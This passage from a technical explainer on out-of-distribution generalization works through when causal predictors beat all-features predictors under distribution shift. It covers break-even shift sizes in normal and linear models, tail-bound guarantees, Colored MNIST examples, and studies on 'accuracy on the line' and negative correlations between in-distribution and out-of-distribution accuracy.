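The exact formula assumes that the score is normally distributed. A common way to relax this assumption is to require only that the score be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with some variance. Normal variables and all bounded variables are sub-Gaussian.

Let $M = yT$ be the score of the all-features classifier multiplied by the true label, so that $M$ is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose that in the new domain $M$ has mean $m$ and is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\kappa$:

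$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(M-m)}\big] \leq e^{t^2\kappa^2/2} \quad \text{for every } t$$

If $m$ is negative, the classifier is wrong on average, and it can be right only when $M$ exceeds its mean by more than $|m|$. The standard tail bound for sub-Gaussian variables limits how often that happens:

$$\text{acc}_Q(f_a) \leq e^{-m^2/(2\kappa^2)}$$

Write $A$ for the accuracy of the causal classifier in the new domain. The causal classifier is certain to win if the bound is below $A$, which is the case when

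$$m < -\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/A)}$$

In the normal example, $m = 1 + 3r$, $\kappa = 2$ and $A = 0.841$, so the condition becomes $m < -1.18$, or $r < -0.73$. The guarantee therefore applies only once the spurious correlation has reversed and reached almost three quarters of its original strength, but the causal classifier wins as soon as $r$ is below 1/3. By the time the guarantee applies, the all-features classifier's accuracy has fallen to 28%.

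Another guarantee uses only the mean and variance of $M$. It follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any variable can exceed its mean by a given amount. The table compares the three thresholds for $r$ with $a = 1$.

| $b$ | Exact break-even | Guarantee from mean and variance | Sub-Gaussian guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | −5.94 | −6.63 |
| 1 | 0.41 | −1.61 | −1.83 |
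| 3 | 0.33 | −0.62 | −0.73 |
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.29 | −0.35 |

Cantelli's inequality gives slightly better thresholds here although it assumes less, because the sub-Gaussian bound is loose for values near the mean. Both guarantees are almost useless for a weak spurious feature. With $b = 0.25$, the feature would have to reverse and become about six times as strong as it was in training.

Closing the gap requires more information about the distribution. Suppose $M$ equals 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Its mean is zero, yet the classifier is right 90% of the time. The same construction works for any accuracy short of 100%, so a guarantee that uses only the mean and a limit on the spread must require the mean of $M$ to be negative. In the normal example, that alone requires $r$ below −1/3. Such a theorem will therefore require a reversal even when a much milder shift would be enough.

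These guarantees also do not cover cases where the spurious features only become noisier. Extra noise leaves the mean of $M$ positive, so neither guarantee applies, even though the causal classifier wins once there is enough noise.

### When a reversal is necessary

A reversal is sufficient under the assumptions above, but it is seldom necessary. It comes closer to being necessary when the causal features are weak. Machlanski and colleagues note that noisy measurement may make them of little use for prediction. If measurement noise lowered $a$ from 1 to 0.25 in both domains while $b$ stayed at 3, the break-even value would drop from 0.33 to 0.22. As $a$ approaches zero, so does $r^*$. Reversal becomes necessary only in the limit, where the causal classifier can only guess and the all-features classifier beats it as long as any of the original correlation remains.

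Outside the normal model, the correlation of each spurious feature with the label may be the wrong quantity to look at, as Jalaldoust and colleagues' example with ten binary causes showed. The share of disagreements that each classifier gets right still gives the correct answer in that example.

For losses that depend on more than the chosen class, a correlation can also do harm by becoming too strong. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) contains an example in which one number sets how a nuisance variable depends on a numerical target. If that number is below −1 or above 5, a predictor designed for the case where the nuisance and the target are unrelated does worse than one that ignores all the features.

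### When the spurious features are redundant

If the causal features contain all the information about the label that the spurious features do, the best all-features classifier can ignore the spurious features. It then makes the same decisions as the causal classifier, however the spurious features change.

This may be the normal situation in computer vision. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), the pictures in the usual image benchmarks look different from one domain to the next, but a single function of the image is the best possible classifier in all of them. PACS, for example, contains the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A dog is recognisable in each style, so an ideal classifier would not need the background.

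Trained networks are not ideal classifiers. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that models use spurious features even in tasks that are easy to learn without them. They trace this to geometric and statistical imbalances that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

The way a model learns can produce such reliance. Suppose shape predicts the label perfectly and colour agrees with it 85% of the time. Code shape as +1 or −1 and colour as +2 or −2, and train a logistic regression by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. If the weights start at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label, which is 1 for shape and 1.4 for colour. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the score,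 so colour now counts 2.8 times as much as shape and determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. Only much longer training would correct this. A model whose training stops early would therefore fail after a reversal, although the best all-features classifier would not.

The case is even harder when colour also agrees with the label in every training image. A classifier based on shape and one based on colour are then equally accurate in training, and both count as the best all-features classifier. Whether the split is well specified depends on which one the training method finds.

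When the training data already contains a reversal, a model can be accurate without using the spurious feature. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes an experiment that adds a domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, the tested methods still did far worse in their worst domain than in a typical one. When the correlation in the added domain was reversed, with 20% agreement, the gap was much smaller.

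The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows why. Suppose the three training domains are equally large and colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in the test domain. Adding the 70% domain to training gives an average agreement of 80%, so the best rule follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, and it scores 10% in the test. Adding the reversed domain instead lowers the average to 63%, below the 75% agreement for shape. The best rule then follows shape instead and scores 75% in every domain. The test domain is the same in both cases, but only the first split is well specified.

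### When the causal features shift as well

The causal classifier loses its constant accuracy if the supposedly stable features also change. Suppose the new domain multiplies the causal mean by a positive number $t$ and the spurious mean by $r$. In the normal model, the accuracies become

$$\text{all features: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{ta + rb}{\sqrt{a+b}}\right), \qquad \text{causal: } \Phi(t\sqrt{a})$$

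and the causal classifier wins only when $r < t\,r^*$. The comparison depends on the ratio of $r$ to $t$, so it is the relative weakening of the spurious features that counts. If both kinds of feature lose half their strength, the all-features classifier scores 84.1% and the causal one 69.1%, and the all-features classifier is still well ahead.

With the causal features at half strength, the spurious features would have to fall to a sixth of their original strength, instead of a third, for the two classifiers to score the same. At a third, the all-features classifier would score 77.3%, eight points more than the causal classifier. A large change in the spurious features is therefore not enough to make a split well specified if the causal features change by a similar proportion.

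## How large a shift does a causal regression model need?

Regression is usually scored by squared error, which makes the break-even shift easy to calculate. In the simplest linear model, the causal predictor has lower error once the spurious feature has shifted by more than its usual spread among cases with the same causes. Figures that do not describe a published experiment come from direct calculation.

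### One cause and one effect

Let a cause $C$ influence a target $Y$, which in turn has an effect $E$:

$$Y = C + u, \qquad E = Y + e$$

The noise terms $u$ and $e$ have mean zero and variances $s$ and $t$, and they are independent of $C$ and of each other. This is the virus model with shorter names, where $C$ is exposure, $Y$ is severity and $E$ is temperature.

The causal predictor is $C$ itself. It misses the target by $u$, so its risk is $s$. The all-features predictor also uses $E$. The difference $E - C$ equals $u + e$, which makes it a noisy measurement of the causal predictor's error. Least squares corrects for part of that difference:

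$$\hat{Y} = C + w(E - C), \qquad w = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

The weight on $E$ is $w$, and the risk in training is $st/(s+t)$, which is always less than $s$.

Now suppose that every value of $E$ in the new domain contains an extra amount $\delta$, independent of the other variables and with mean square $d$. A thermometer that reads too high adds a constant, and an imprecise one adds random noise. In both cases the all-features prediction moves by $w\delta$, while the causal prediction does not move. The risks become

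$$\text{all features: } \frac{st}{s+t} + d\left(\frac{s}{s+t}\right)^2, \qquad \text{causal: } s$$

They are equal when $d = s + t$. With $s = t = 1$, the break-even shift has a mean square of 2:

| Mean square of the shift, $d$ | All-features risk | Causal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 (break-even) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 |

The sum $s + t$ is the variance of $E$ given $C$. In the virus model, it measures how much temperature varied in training among people with the same exposure. The causal predictor wins when the root-mean-square shift is larger than the corresponding standard deviation, $\sqrt{s + t}$.

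In the training domain described at the start, $s$ was 10 and $t$ was 1, so the break-even shift has a mean square of 11. The cheaper thermometers added a variance of only 1, but they would have had to raise the noise variance from 1 to 12 before exposure alone gave better predictions. In general, the noise variance has to rise from $t$ to $s + 2t$, so it must more than double, as in the normal model for classifiers.

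Because only the mean square matters, a few large errors can do as much harm as many small ones. With $s = t = 1$, the two predictors perform equally well if every reading of $E$ is off by 1.4, or if one reading in ten is off by 4.5.

### At break-even, half the correction is right

The effect remains useful at the break-even point, as the spurious feature did in the classification model. A predictor refitted to the new domain would put a weight of $s/(s+t+d)$ on $E$, which is half the training weight when $d = s + t$. With $s = t = 1$ and $d = 2$, the refitted predictor's risk would be 0.75, compared with 1 for each of the original predictors.

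This halving is a general property of squared error. Take any causal predictor $f_c$ and any all-features predictor $f_a$, and blend them in proportions $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$. The risk of the blend is

$$R(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - f_c - \alpha(f_a - f_c)\big)^2\Big]$$

The risk is a parabola in $\alpha$, symmetric about its minimum. The causal predictor ($\alpha = 0$) and the all-features predictor ($\alpha = 1$) therefore have equal risk exactly when the best $\alpha$ is $1/2$. In training the best $\alpha$ is 1, because no predictor improves on $f_a$ there. The causal predictor has lower risk in a new domain if and only if the best $\alpha$ there is below $1/2$.

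The rule holds for non-linear models and for any distribution of the features. The causal predictor wins once the all-features predictor's corrections are more than twice as large as they should be. This happens well before the corrections point the wrong way on balance, which would make the best $\alpha$ negative.

### When the spurious relation itself weakens

Machlanski and colleagues change the strength of a relation instead of adding a shift to a feature. Their simulated data follow the equation below, with $\lambda$ for the multiplier and $\mathbf{z}$ for the non-causal features:

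$$y = ax + \lambda\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{z} + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Machlanski and colleagues fit linear regressions to data with $\lambda = 1$, using either $x$ alone or both $x$ and $\mathbf{z}$, and test them at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$.

A short calculation finds the point between these two settings where the winner changes. Suppose that $\mathbf{z}$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, and let $V$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{z}$. The all-features model has learned the full effect of $\mathbf{z}$, so it is wrong by the part that has disappeared. The model based on $x$ is wrong by the part that remains:

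$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-\lambda)^2 V, \qquad \text{causal: } 1 + \lambda^2 V$$

The two models have equal risk at $\lambda = 1/2$, whatever $\mathbf{b}$ is. A larger $\mathbf{b}$ increases $V$ and so widens the gap between their risks at other values of $\lambda$. If $V = 1$, the all-features model has a risk of 1 in training and the causal model has a risk of 2. At $\lambda = 1/2$, both have a risk of 1.25. The full reversal is at $\lambda = 2$, four times the break-even value, and there the all-features model has a risk of 5 and the causal model has a risk of 2.

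One can object to calling $x$ the causal feature here. If the equation describes how the world produces $y$, then the features in $\mathbf{z}$ are also direct causes of $y$, and the model based on $x$ omits them. Changing $\lambda$ would then change the size of their effect, and the invariance argument excludes such changes in the target's own mechanism. The label "non-causal" fits better if $\mathbf{z}$ is only a marker for some unmeasured cause of $y$ and its relation to that cause changes. The risks are the same under either reading because they depend only on the joint distribution, so the experiment supports dropping features whose relation to the target changes a lot, whether or not they are causes.

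Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, avoid this ambiguity by specifying the causal graph of their simulation. Their models predict lung cancer from smoking and diet, with or without lung volume, a common effect of other variables in the graph. The models are trained on a simulated observational study and then make predictions for a simulated randomised trial, where lung volume no longer correlates with the treatment. Models with all three features predicted better in the observational study, while those with only smoking and diet predicted better in the trial. This experiment also compares only two settings.

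### Which variable shifts

In the model with one cause and one effect, only a shift in $E$ gives the causal predictor an advantage. The table gives the risks with $s = t = 1$ when a shift of mean square $d$ acts on each variable in turn and affects everything downstream.

| Variable that shifts | All-features risk | Causal risk |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ (exposure) | 0.5 | 1 |
| $Y$ (severity) | $0.5 + 0.25d$ | $1 + d$ |
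| $E$ (temperature) | $0.5 + 0.25d$ | 1 |

More exposure leaves both predictors' risks unchanged, because severity and temperature still depend on it as before. A more dangerous variant of the virus, which shifts $Y$, raises the causal predictor's risk more than the all-features predictor's. The causal predictor's inputs don't reflect the change, whereas the all-features predictor also uses temperature, which rises and lets it correct for part of the shift. The gap between their risks grows with the size of the shift.

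Hidden causes complicate the picture. Rothenhäusler and colleagues study a linear example with one observed feature $X$, which is a true cause of $Y$, and a hidden confounder $H$. In their illustration, $X$ and $Y$ could be the activity of two genes and $H$ that of a third gene that regulates both. The training data come from two equally large domains, and the equations are

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

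where $A$ is $+1$ in one domain and $-1$ in the other, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Least squares gives about 1.67, because a high value of $X$ also suggests a high value of $H$. The two predictors use the same feature and differ only in its coefficient.

In the test data, a fixed shift $\delta$ replaces $A$. The causal coefficient has a risk of 5 whatever the shift, while least squares has a risk of $(29 + 4\delta^2)/9$. The least-squares risk is 3.2 without a shift and reaches 5 at $\delta = 2$, twice the size of the shifts in training. At that point the best coefficient is 1.33, midway between the causal and least-squares coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate their equations with a shift of 1.8, where least squares still has the lower risk, about 4.7. They use the example to motivate anchor regression, a method that aims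 to predict well under shifts up to a chosen size.

The same example gives the opposite result if the shift acts on $H$ instead of $X$. The causal coefficient then has a risk of $5 + 4\delta^2$ and least squares has about $3.2 + 1.8\delta^2$, so least squares has the lower risk at every size of shift. A change in $H$ affects $Y$ directly as well as through $X$, and the larger least-squares coefficient captures more of the total effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show a similar result for shifts in a hidden confounder and conclude that causal coefficients do not protect against arbitrary changes.

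Many non-causal features are useful precisely because they track a cause that nobody measured. A laboratory test can reflect a patient's underlying condition, for instance. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulate such a case with an observed cause $C$, a hidden cause $U$ and a proxy $P$ for the hidden cause:

$$Y = C + U + \eta_1, \qquad P = U - C + \eta_2$$

Zuo and Wang compare a regression on $C$ with one on $C$ and the proxy $P$. They perturb one variable at a time, with perturbations of size 0 to 4, in a model where all the causes and noise terms have variance 1. Including $P$ lowers the error until the perturbation of $P$ itself becomes strong.

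Predictors fitted to unshifted data have exact risks of 1.5 with the proxy $P$ and 2 without it. Adding noise to $P$ cancels the proxy's advantage when the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the mean of the hidden cause moves by 4 instead, the risk is 5.5 with the proxy and 18 without it. So two shifts of the same size can favour different predictors, depending on whether they affect the hidden cause or its proxy.

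### The simulations of Nastl and Hardt

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study sixteen real prediction tasks and also test these ideas in a simulation. The simulated target has causal, anti-causal and spurious features, with confounders for each kind. The mechanisms are either linear, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1, or neural networks with random weights. All the noise is standard normal, and the task is to classify whether the target is above zero.

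The models are logistic regressions and neural networks, each trained on 1,000 examples using the causal features, the causal and anti-causal features, or all features. Each model is then tested on 1,000 examples from a shifted version of the same system. The shift acts on the target, one kind of feature, or one of the confounders, and its size ranges from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1.

Nastl and Hardt found that using all features gave the best accuracy in almost every case. The one exception they report is a shift in the anti-causal features alone, where the causal features did best only after a strong shift. They do not quantify "strong". Their plots show examples with randomly drawn mechanisms, so the size of shift at which causal features start to do best in one example would not carry over to another with different weights.

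The calculations above explain much of this pattern. A shift in the target favours the anti-causal features, which respond to it, and a shift in the causes leaves those features as informative as before. Only a direct shift in an anti-causal feature makes that feature misleading while the causal features remain reliable.

By the same reasoning, a large enough shift in the spurious features should also favour the causal features. It did not, probably because the all-features model still had its anti-causal features, which this shift did not affect. If these provide most of the model's advantage and the spurious features have small weights, the spurious features would have to shift very far to cancel that advantage.

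The simulation follows the design of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who also increase a shift step by step, but "causal" means different things in the two experiments. In the two-gene example, the causal predictor uses the true causal coefficient, and it wins when the cause shifts far enough. Nastl and Hardt train an ordinary model on the causal features, so its coefficients can absorb the influence of a confounder. Applied to the two genes, their procedure would give 1.67 for both the causal features and all features, since $X$ is the only feature. Their result therefore concerns the choice of features and provides little evidence about how a model with the true causal coefficients would have done.

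### Why no single number answers the question

Besides the variable that shifts, the break-even point depends on the loss, the form of the shift and the other features in the model.

The size of shift needed depends on the loss, as it did on Colored MNIST. Suppose that $C$ has mean zero and variance 1, that $s = t = 1$, and that the task is to predict only whether $Y$ is above zero, as in the simulations of Nastl and Hardt. If we classify by the sign of each prediction, the all-features predictor is right 83.3% of the time in training and the causal predictor 75%. Under squared error, the two predictors have equal error at $d = 2$, whether the shift is a constant or random noise. For equal accuracy, a constant shift in $E$ has to reach 1.47 (a mean square of about 2.1), and random noise has to reach a mean square of 3. Noise does relatively little harm to accuracy because a very large error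 counts the same as a small one that leads to the same wrong class.

When predictors are compared by accuracy, the break-even point also depends on the variance of $C$. If that variance were 0.25 instead of 1, the causal predictor would be less accurate and would break even only when the noise in $E$ had a mean square of 6. Under squared error the break-even value would still be 2, because the variance of $C$ does not affect either predictor's error as long as $E$ responds to $C$ only through $Y$.

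Further effects of the target can raise or lower the break-even point. Add another effect to the original model, so that $E_1$ and $E_2$ both equal $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The all-features predictor now gives each a weight of 1/3 and has a risk of 1/3 in training. The mean square at which it loses to the causal predictor depends on how the two effects shift:

| Shift | Break-even mean square for each shifted effect |
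|---|---|
| Only $E_1$ shifts | 6 |
| Both shift independently | 3 |
| Both shift by the same amount | 1.5 |
| They shift by equal amounts in opposite directions | None, since the errors cancel |

To break even, a shift in one effect must be three times as large, in mean square, as when the model had only one effect. If a common source of error moves both effects together, the break-even value drops below the original 2. Predicting whether the causal model will win therefore requires knowing both the size of the shift in each feature and whether the features move together.

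When only $E_1$ shifts, the causal predictor may be the wrong one to compare with the all-features predictor. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. If the new population has a different mix of skin tones, one symptom's relation to the disease may change while the other's stays the same. The second symptom is then worth keeping as a feature, like the antibody level in the virus model.

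In the model with two effects, the predictor based on $C$ and $E_2$ has a risk of 0.5. It beats the all-features predictor once the mean square of the shift in $E_1$ exceeds 1.5, while the predictor based on $C$ alone does so only once the mean square exceeds 6. The predictor based on $C$ alone is never the best of the three, whatever the size of the shift.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that, in linear causal models, large shifts produce large differences in risk between candidate predictors. Even with unlimited training data, the number of labelled examples needed from the new domain to identify the better of two candidates is inversely proportional to the difference in their risks. In the model with one effect and $s = t = 1$, the causal predictor's risk is lower by 0.5 at $d = 4$ but by only 0.05 at $d = 2.2$, near the break-even point. Identifying the better predictor at $d = 2.2$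 would therefore take about ten times as many labelled examples as at $d = 4$, though choosing the wrong one would add only a tenth as much risk.

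## What does accuracy on the line reveal about the size of a shift?

With real images or text, nobody can list the causal and spurious features and measure how far each has shifted. Researchers have instead looked for indirect evidence in the accuracies of many trained models. On many datasets, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, and a line fits the results closely. Whether this "accuracy on the line" shows that the shift is too small for the causal predictor to win depends on which models the researchers compare. Figures that do not describe a published experiment come from direct calculation, as before.

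### How researchers measure the pattern

The name comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, they trained many models on the ID data, varying the architecture, the training method, the random seed and the amount of data. They then measured each model's accuracy on both test sets and plotted one point per model.

Before fitting a line, they transformed both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into 3, which spreads out the models near 100%.

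Researchers had already found such lines when they rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks. Miller and colleagues looked for them in more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, and under other kinds of shift. In one comparison, they tested 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and on a newly collected version of its test set. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.997$). The models often did clearly worse on the new data, but the size of the drop could be predicted from their accuracy on the original test set.

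According to Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, people commonly take this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models gained ID accuracy by using correlations that cause errors elsewhere, the models with the highest ID accuracy should do worse out of distribution, but they did better. Salaudeen attributes the pattern to the benchmarks. He told Stanford HAI that benchmarks with accuracy on the line "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore", so they cannot test whether a model would ignore one.

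### What the slope measures

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines occur. Two classes have normally distributed features, and the new domain multiplies the mean of every feature by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation of the noise by $\gamma$. It also moves the means a fixed distance in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

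With $d$ features, the error in this approximation is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost at right angles to any fixed weight vector.

The slope therefore measures how much all the features weaken together. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, an ID accuracy of 97.7% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 92%, and 84.1% corresponds to about 76%. Because causal and spurious features weaken by the same factor, the shift could be large without favouring the causal classifier.

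### The measure-zero theorem

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reported that benchmarks with a reversal lack a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In their 2025 paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues sharpened this into a theorem (3.8 in one version). A shift is well-specified if the causal classifier beats the all-features classifier out of distribution. The theorem states that well-specified shifts with a perfect positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy have measure zero.

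The definition of closeness to the line uses a slope $k$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Every model $f$ in the comparison must satisfy

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \leq \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero for a perfect line. In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues note that the size of the correlation is at least roughly $1 - \epsilon/(|k|\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the transformed OOD accuracies. For the same $\epsilon$, this lower bound is therefore weaker when the models all have similar OOD accuracies.

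The theorem holds partly because models on a perfect line with a positive slope have the same order on both axes, while a well-specified split reverses the order of the all-features and causal classifiers. A perfect positive line is therefore impossible if both classifiers are among the models.

If each of the two points can be off the line by $\epsilon$, the classifiers' order can reverse when the all-features classifier's lead in training, on the probit scale, is less than $2\epsilon$. In the normal model with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, that lead is 1, so a reversal would require $\epsilon$ above 0.5, which is a poor fit. With a weak spurious feature, $b = 0.25$, the lead is only 0.12, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.06 is enough. A weak spurious feature can therefore become harmful even when the points fit the line tightly.

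Researchers seldom have the causal classifier among their models, so they need an argument that works without it. Scale the score of each linear classifier so that its variance within each class is 1. Let $C$ be what the causal features contribute to the average score in favour of the correct class, and $S$ what the spurious features contribute. If the new domain multiplies the causal means by $t$ and the spurious means by $r$, the transformed accuracies are

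$$\text{ID: } C + S, \qquad \text{OOD: } tC + rS$$

If the models differ in the ratio of $C$ to $S$, they fall on a perfect line of the kind defined above only when $r = t$. On a chart of all possible pairs $(t, r)$, the pairs with $r = t$ form a line, which has no area. These pairs therefore have "measure zero", meaning that a shift drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have probability zero of satisfying $r = t$.

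Real shifts are not random draws of this kind. For example, a blurry camera might weaken every feature by nearly the same factor. More importantly, real accuracies never lie exactly on a line, so a statement about $\epsilon = 0$ does not apply to them directly. In the normal model, exact lines have measure zero among both well-specified and misspecified shifts, so the useful question is how often well-specified shifts produce a nearly exact line.

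### A tight line under a large shift

They can do so whenever all the models combine their features in the same proportions. Take the normal model with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, and suppose that the spurious correlation disappears ($r = 0$) while the causal features stay the same. The table compares the all-features classifier with two weaker versions that also give weight to irrelevant features, which shrinks $C$ and $S$ by the same factor.

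| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All features, $C$ and $S$ at half size | 84.1% | 59.9% |
| All features, $C$ and $S$ at three quarters | 93.3% | 64.6% |
| All features, full size | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| Causal | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The three classifiers that use all features lie exactly on a line with a positive slope. Someone who saw only those three would conclude that better ID accuracy leads to better OOD accuracy. The causal classifier is above the line, with OOD accuracy 24 points higher than that of the model with the same ID accuracy.

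This does not contradict the theorem. The line is exact only because the irrelevant features stay irrelevant. If the shift also moved their means in a random direction, the points would no longer lie exactly on a line, but they would stay close to one. For 10,000 irrelevant features with noise of variance 1 and a move of length 0.5, the typical displacement is at most 0.005 on the probit scale.

The proportions don't have to be identical. Suppose that $C$ and $S$ vary equally across models and have a correlation of $\rho$, because better training improves the use of both. When the spurious correlation disappears, $R^2$ is $(1 + \rho)/2$, so a $\rho$ of 0.9 gives an $R^2$ of 0.95.

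Trained models may often be this similar. Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it. Models that had learned from a different source sometimes followed a different line. Networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed one closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. In a wildlife dataset, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, although both faced the same shift. A line's position therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on the data.

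A line also appears when there is no harmful spurious feature to exploit. If $S$ is zero for every model, $r$ has no effect, so the image backgrounds could change completely without affecting the line.

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed an explanation with two conditions. As summarised in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022), examples must have similar probabilities in both distributions, and a model must rarely be right where a more accurate model is wrong. The second condition can preserve the order of the models by itself. If the more accurate model were right on every example that the other got right, it would be at least as accurate under any reweighting of those examples, however extreme, so we could not infer the size of the shift from the order of the models.

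### When the correlation turns negative

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify conditions under which models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. The conditions are that some training labels are wrong, the model fits them, and the data contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. The relevant features cannot explain a wrong label, so the model memorises it by giving weight to nuisance features. Spurious features can make this worse because they are often easier to learn than the relevant features, which the model then neglects and treats as additional nuisance features.

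Their theorem covers a linear classifier and a shift that moves only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier uses $n$ of these, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. On average the shift pushes against the weights by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight, and it varies independently across features with sub-Gaussian parameter $\sigma$. Let $B$ be the highest score of any example in the positive class, and suppose that $B$ is less than $n\tau\gamma$. Then the shift turns each positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least

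$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n(\tau\gamma - B/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

For example, when $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $B = 5$, the guaranteed probability is 43% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 200. Each push is small compared with the noise, but their combined effect dominates the score.

The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy depends on the direction of the shift. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, and they shifted each nuisance feature opposite to the sign of the trained model's weight on it. More training data then raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The positive correlation returned as they turned the shift towards a right angle with the weights. Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that the shift's direction is independent of the model, so the two results describe opposite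 cases. Reversing a spurious correlation has a similar effect to Sanyal and colleagues' shift, although a real shift does not adapt to each model. This is because training gives every model weight in the direction that reverses.

Sanyal and colleagues also experimented on images, using a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the label in 35% of the images in one training domain, 70% in the other and 10% of the test images. They trained networks between 16 and 2,048 units wide until each fitted every training label. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when few labels were wrong and negatively correlated when many were, although the colour shift was the same each time.

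If these percentages are agreement rates, colour matched the label in only 52.5% of the pooled training images. Shape then predicts the label better than colour unless nearly half the labels are wrong, so the best rule using all features follows shape and always agrees with the causal rule. The split is not well specified, and the negative correlation comes from the networks memorising wrong labels. A negative correlation therefore does not prove that the causal predictor would win.

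The satellite experiment used five categories of object, including military facilities. Sanyal and colleagues linked each category to a region of the world in 90% of the training images and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. They fine-tuned about 400 networks and tested them on later images from the original dataset, which did not have the added link.

Networks that fitted all the corrupted labels showed a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. With clean labels, this correlation was positive, even though the test removed a strong artificial correlation. When networks did not fully fit the corrupted labels, for instance because training stopped early, it was positive but weaker. Without the link between region and category, corrupted labels produced almost no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

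The networks that fitted all the corrupted labels had the same training data and test images as those that did not, so the size of the shift cannot explain why one group showed a negative correlation and the other a positive one. The experiment included no network that ignored the region, so the clean-label result does not show that such a network would have done better.

### Earlier evidence from varied models

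Teney and colleagues had already found negative correlations in real data. Their main example is Camelyon17, in which a model must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Among the resulting 1,000 models, those built on the same network usually showed a negative trend, though their ID accuracies differed little.

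To get more variety, Teney and colleagues trained 24,000 more models with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The negative trend was now obvious, with OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy up to a point and then falling. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the points formed a vertical strip and the negative trend was no longer visible. They argue that earlier studies missed such trends by comparing too narrow a range of models.

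The normal model produces the same rise and fall. A series of classifiers can run from the causal one to the all-features one by giving increasing weight to the spurious feature. ID accuracy rises throughout the series. If the spurious correlation has disappeared, OOD accuracy falls from 84.1% to 69.1%, whereas the models in the table above had a positive trend under the same shift.

After a milder shift, OOD accuracy rises and then falls as ID accuracy increases. If the spurious mean keeps two thirds of its size, OOD accuracy peaks at 93.7%, in a classifier with 97.5% ID accuracy. The all-features classifier has slightly higher ID accuracy (97.7%) and slightly lower OOD accuracy (93.3%), but it still beats the causal classifier by more than nine points OOD. A decline among the most accurate models shows that they rely too heavily on the spurious feature for the new domain, but it does not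 show that the shift has passed the break-even point.

Some of Teney and colleagues' other results look like this. They found negative trends, to different extents, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, a synthetic set of bird images whose designers reversed the link between bird and background. In a set of yearbook portraits from different periods, the trend was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

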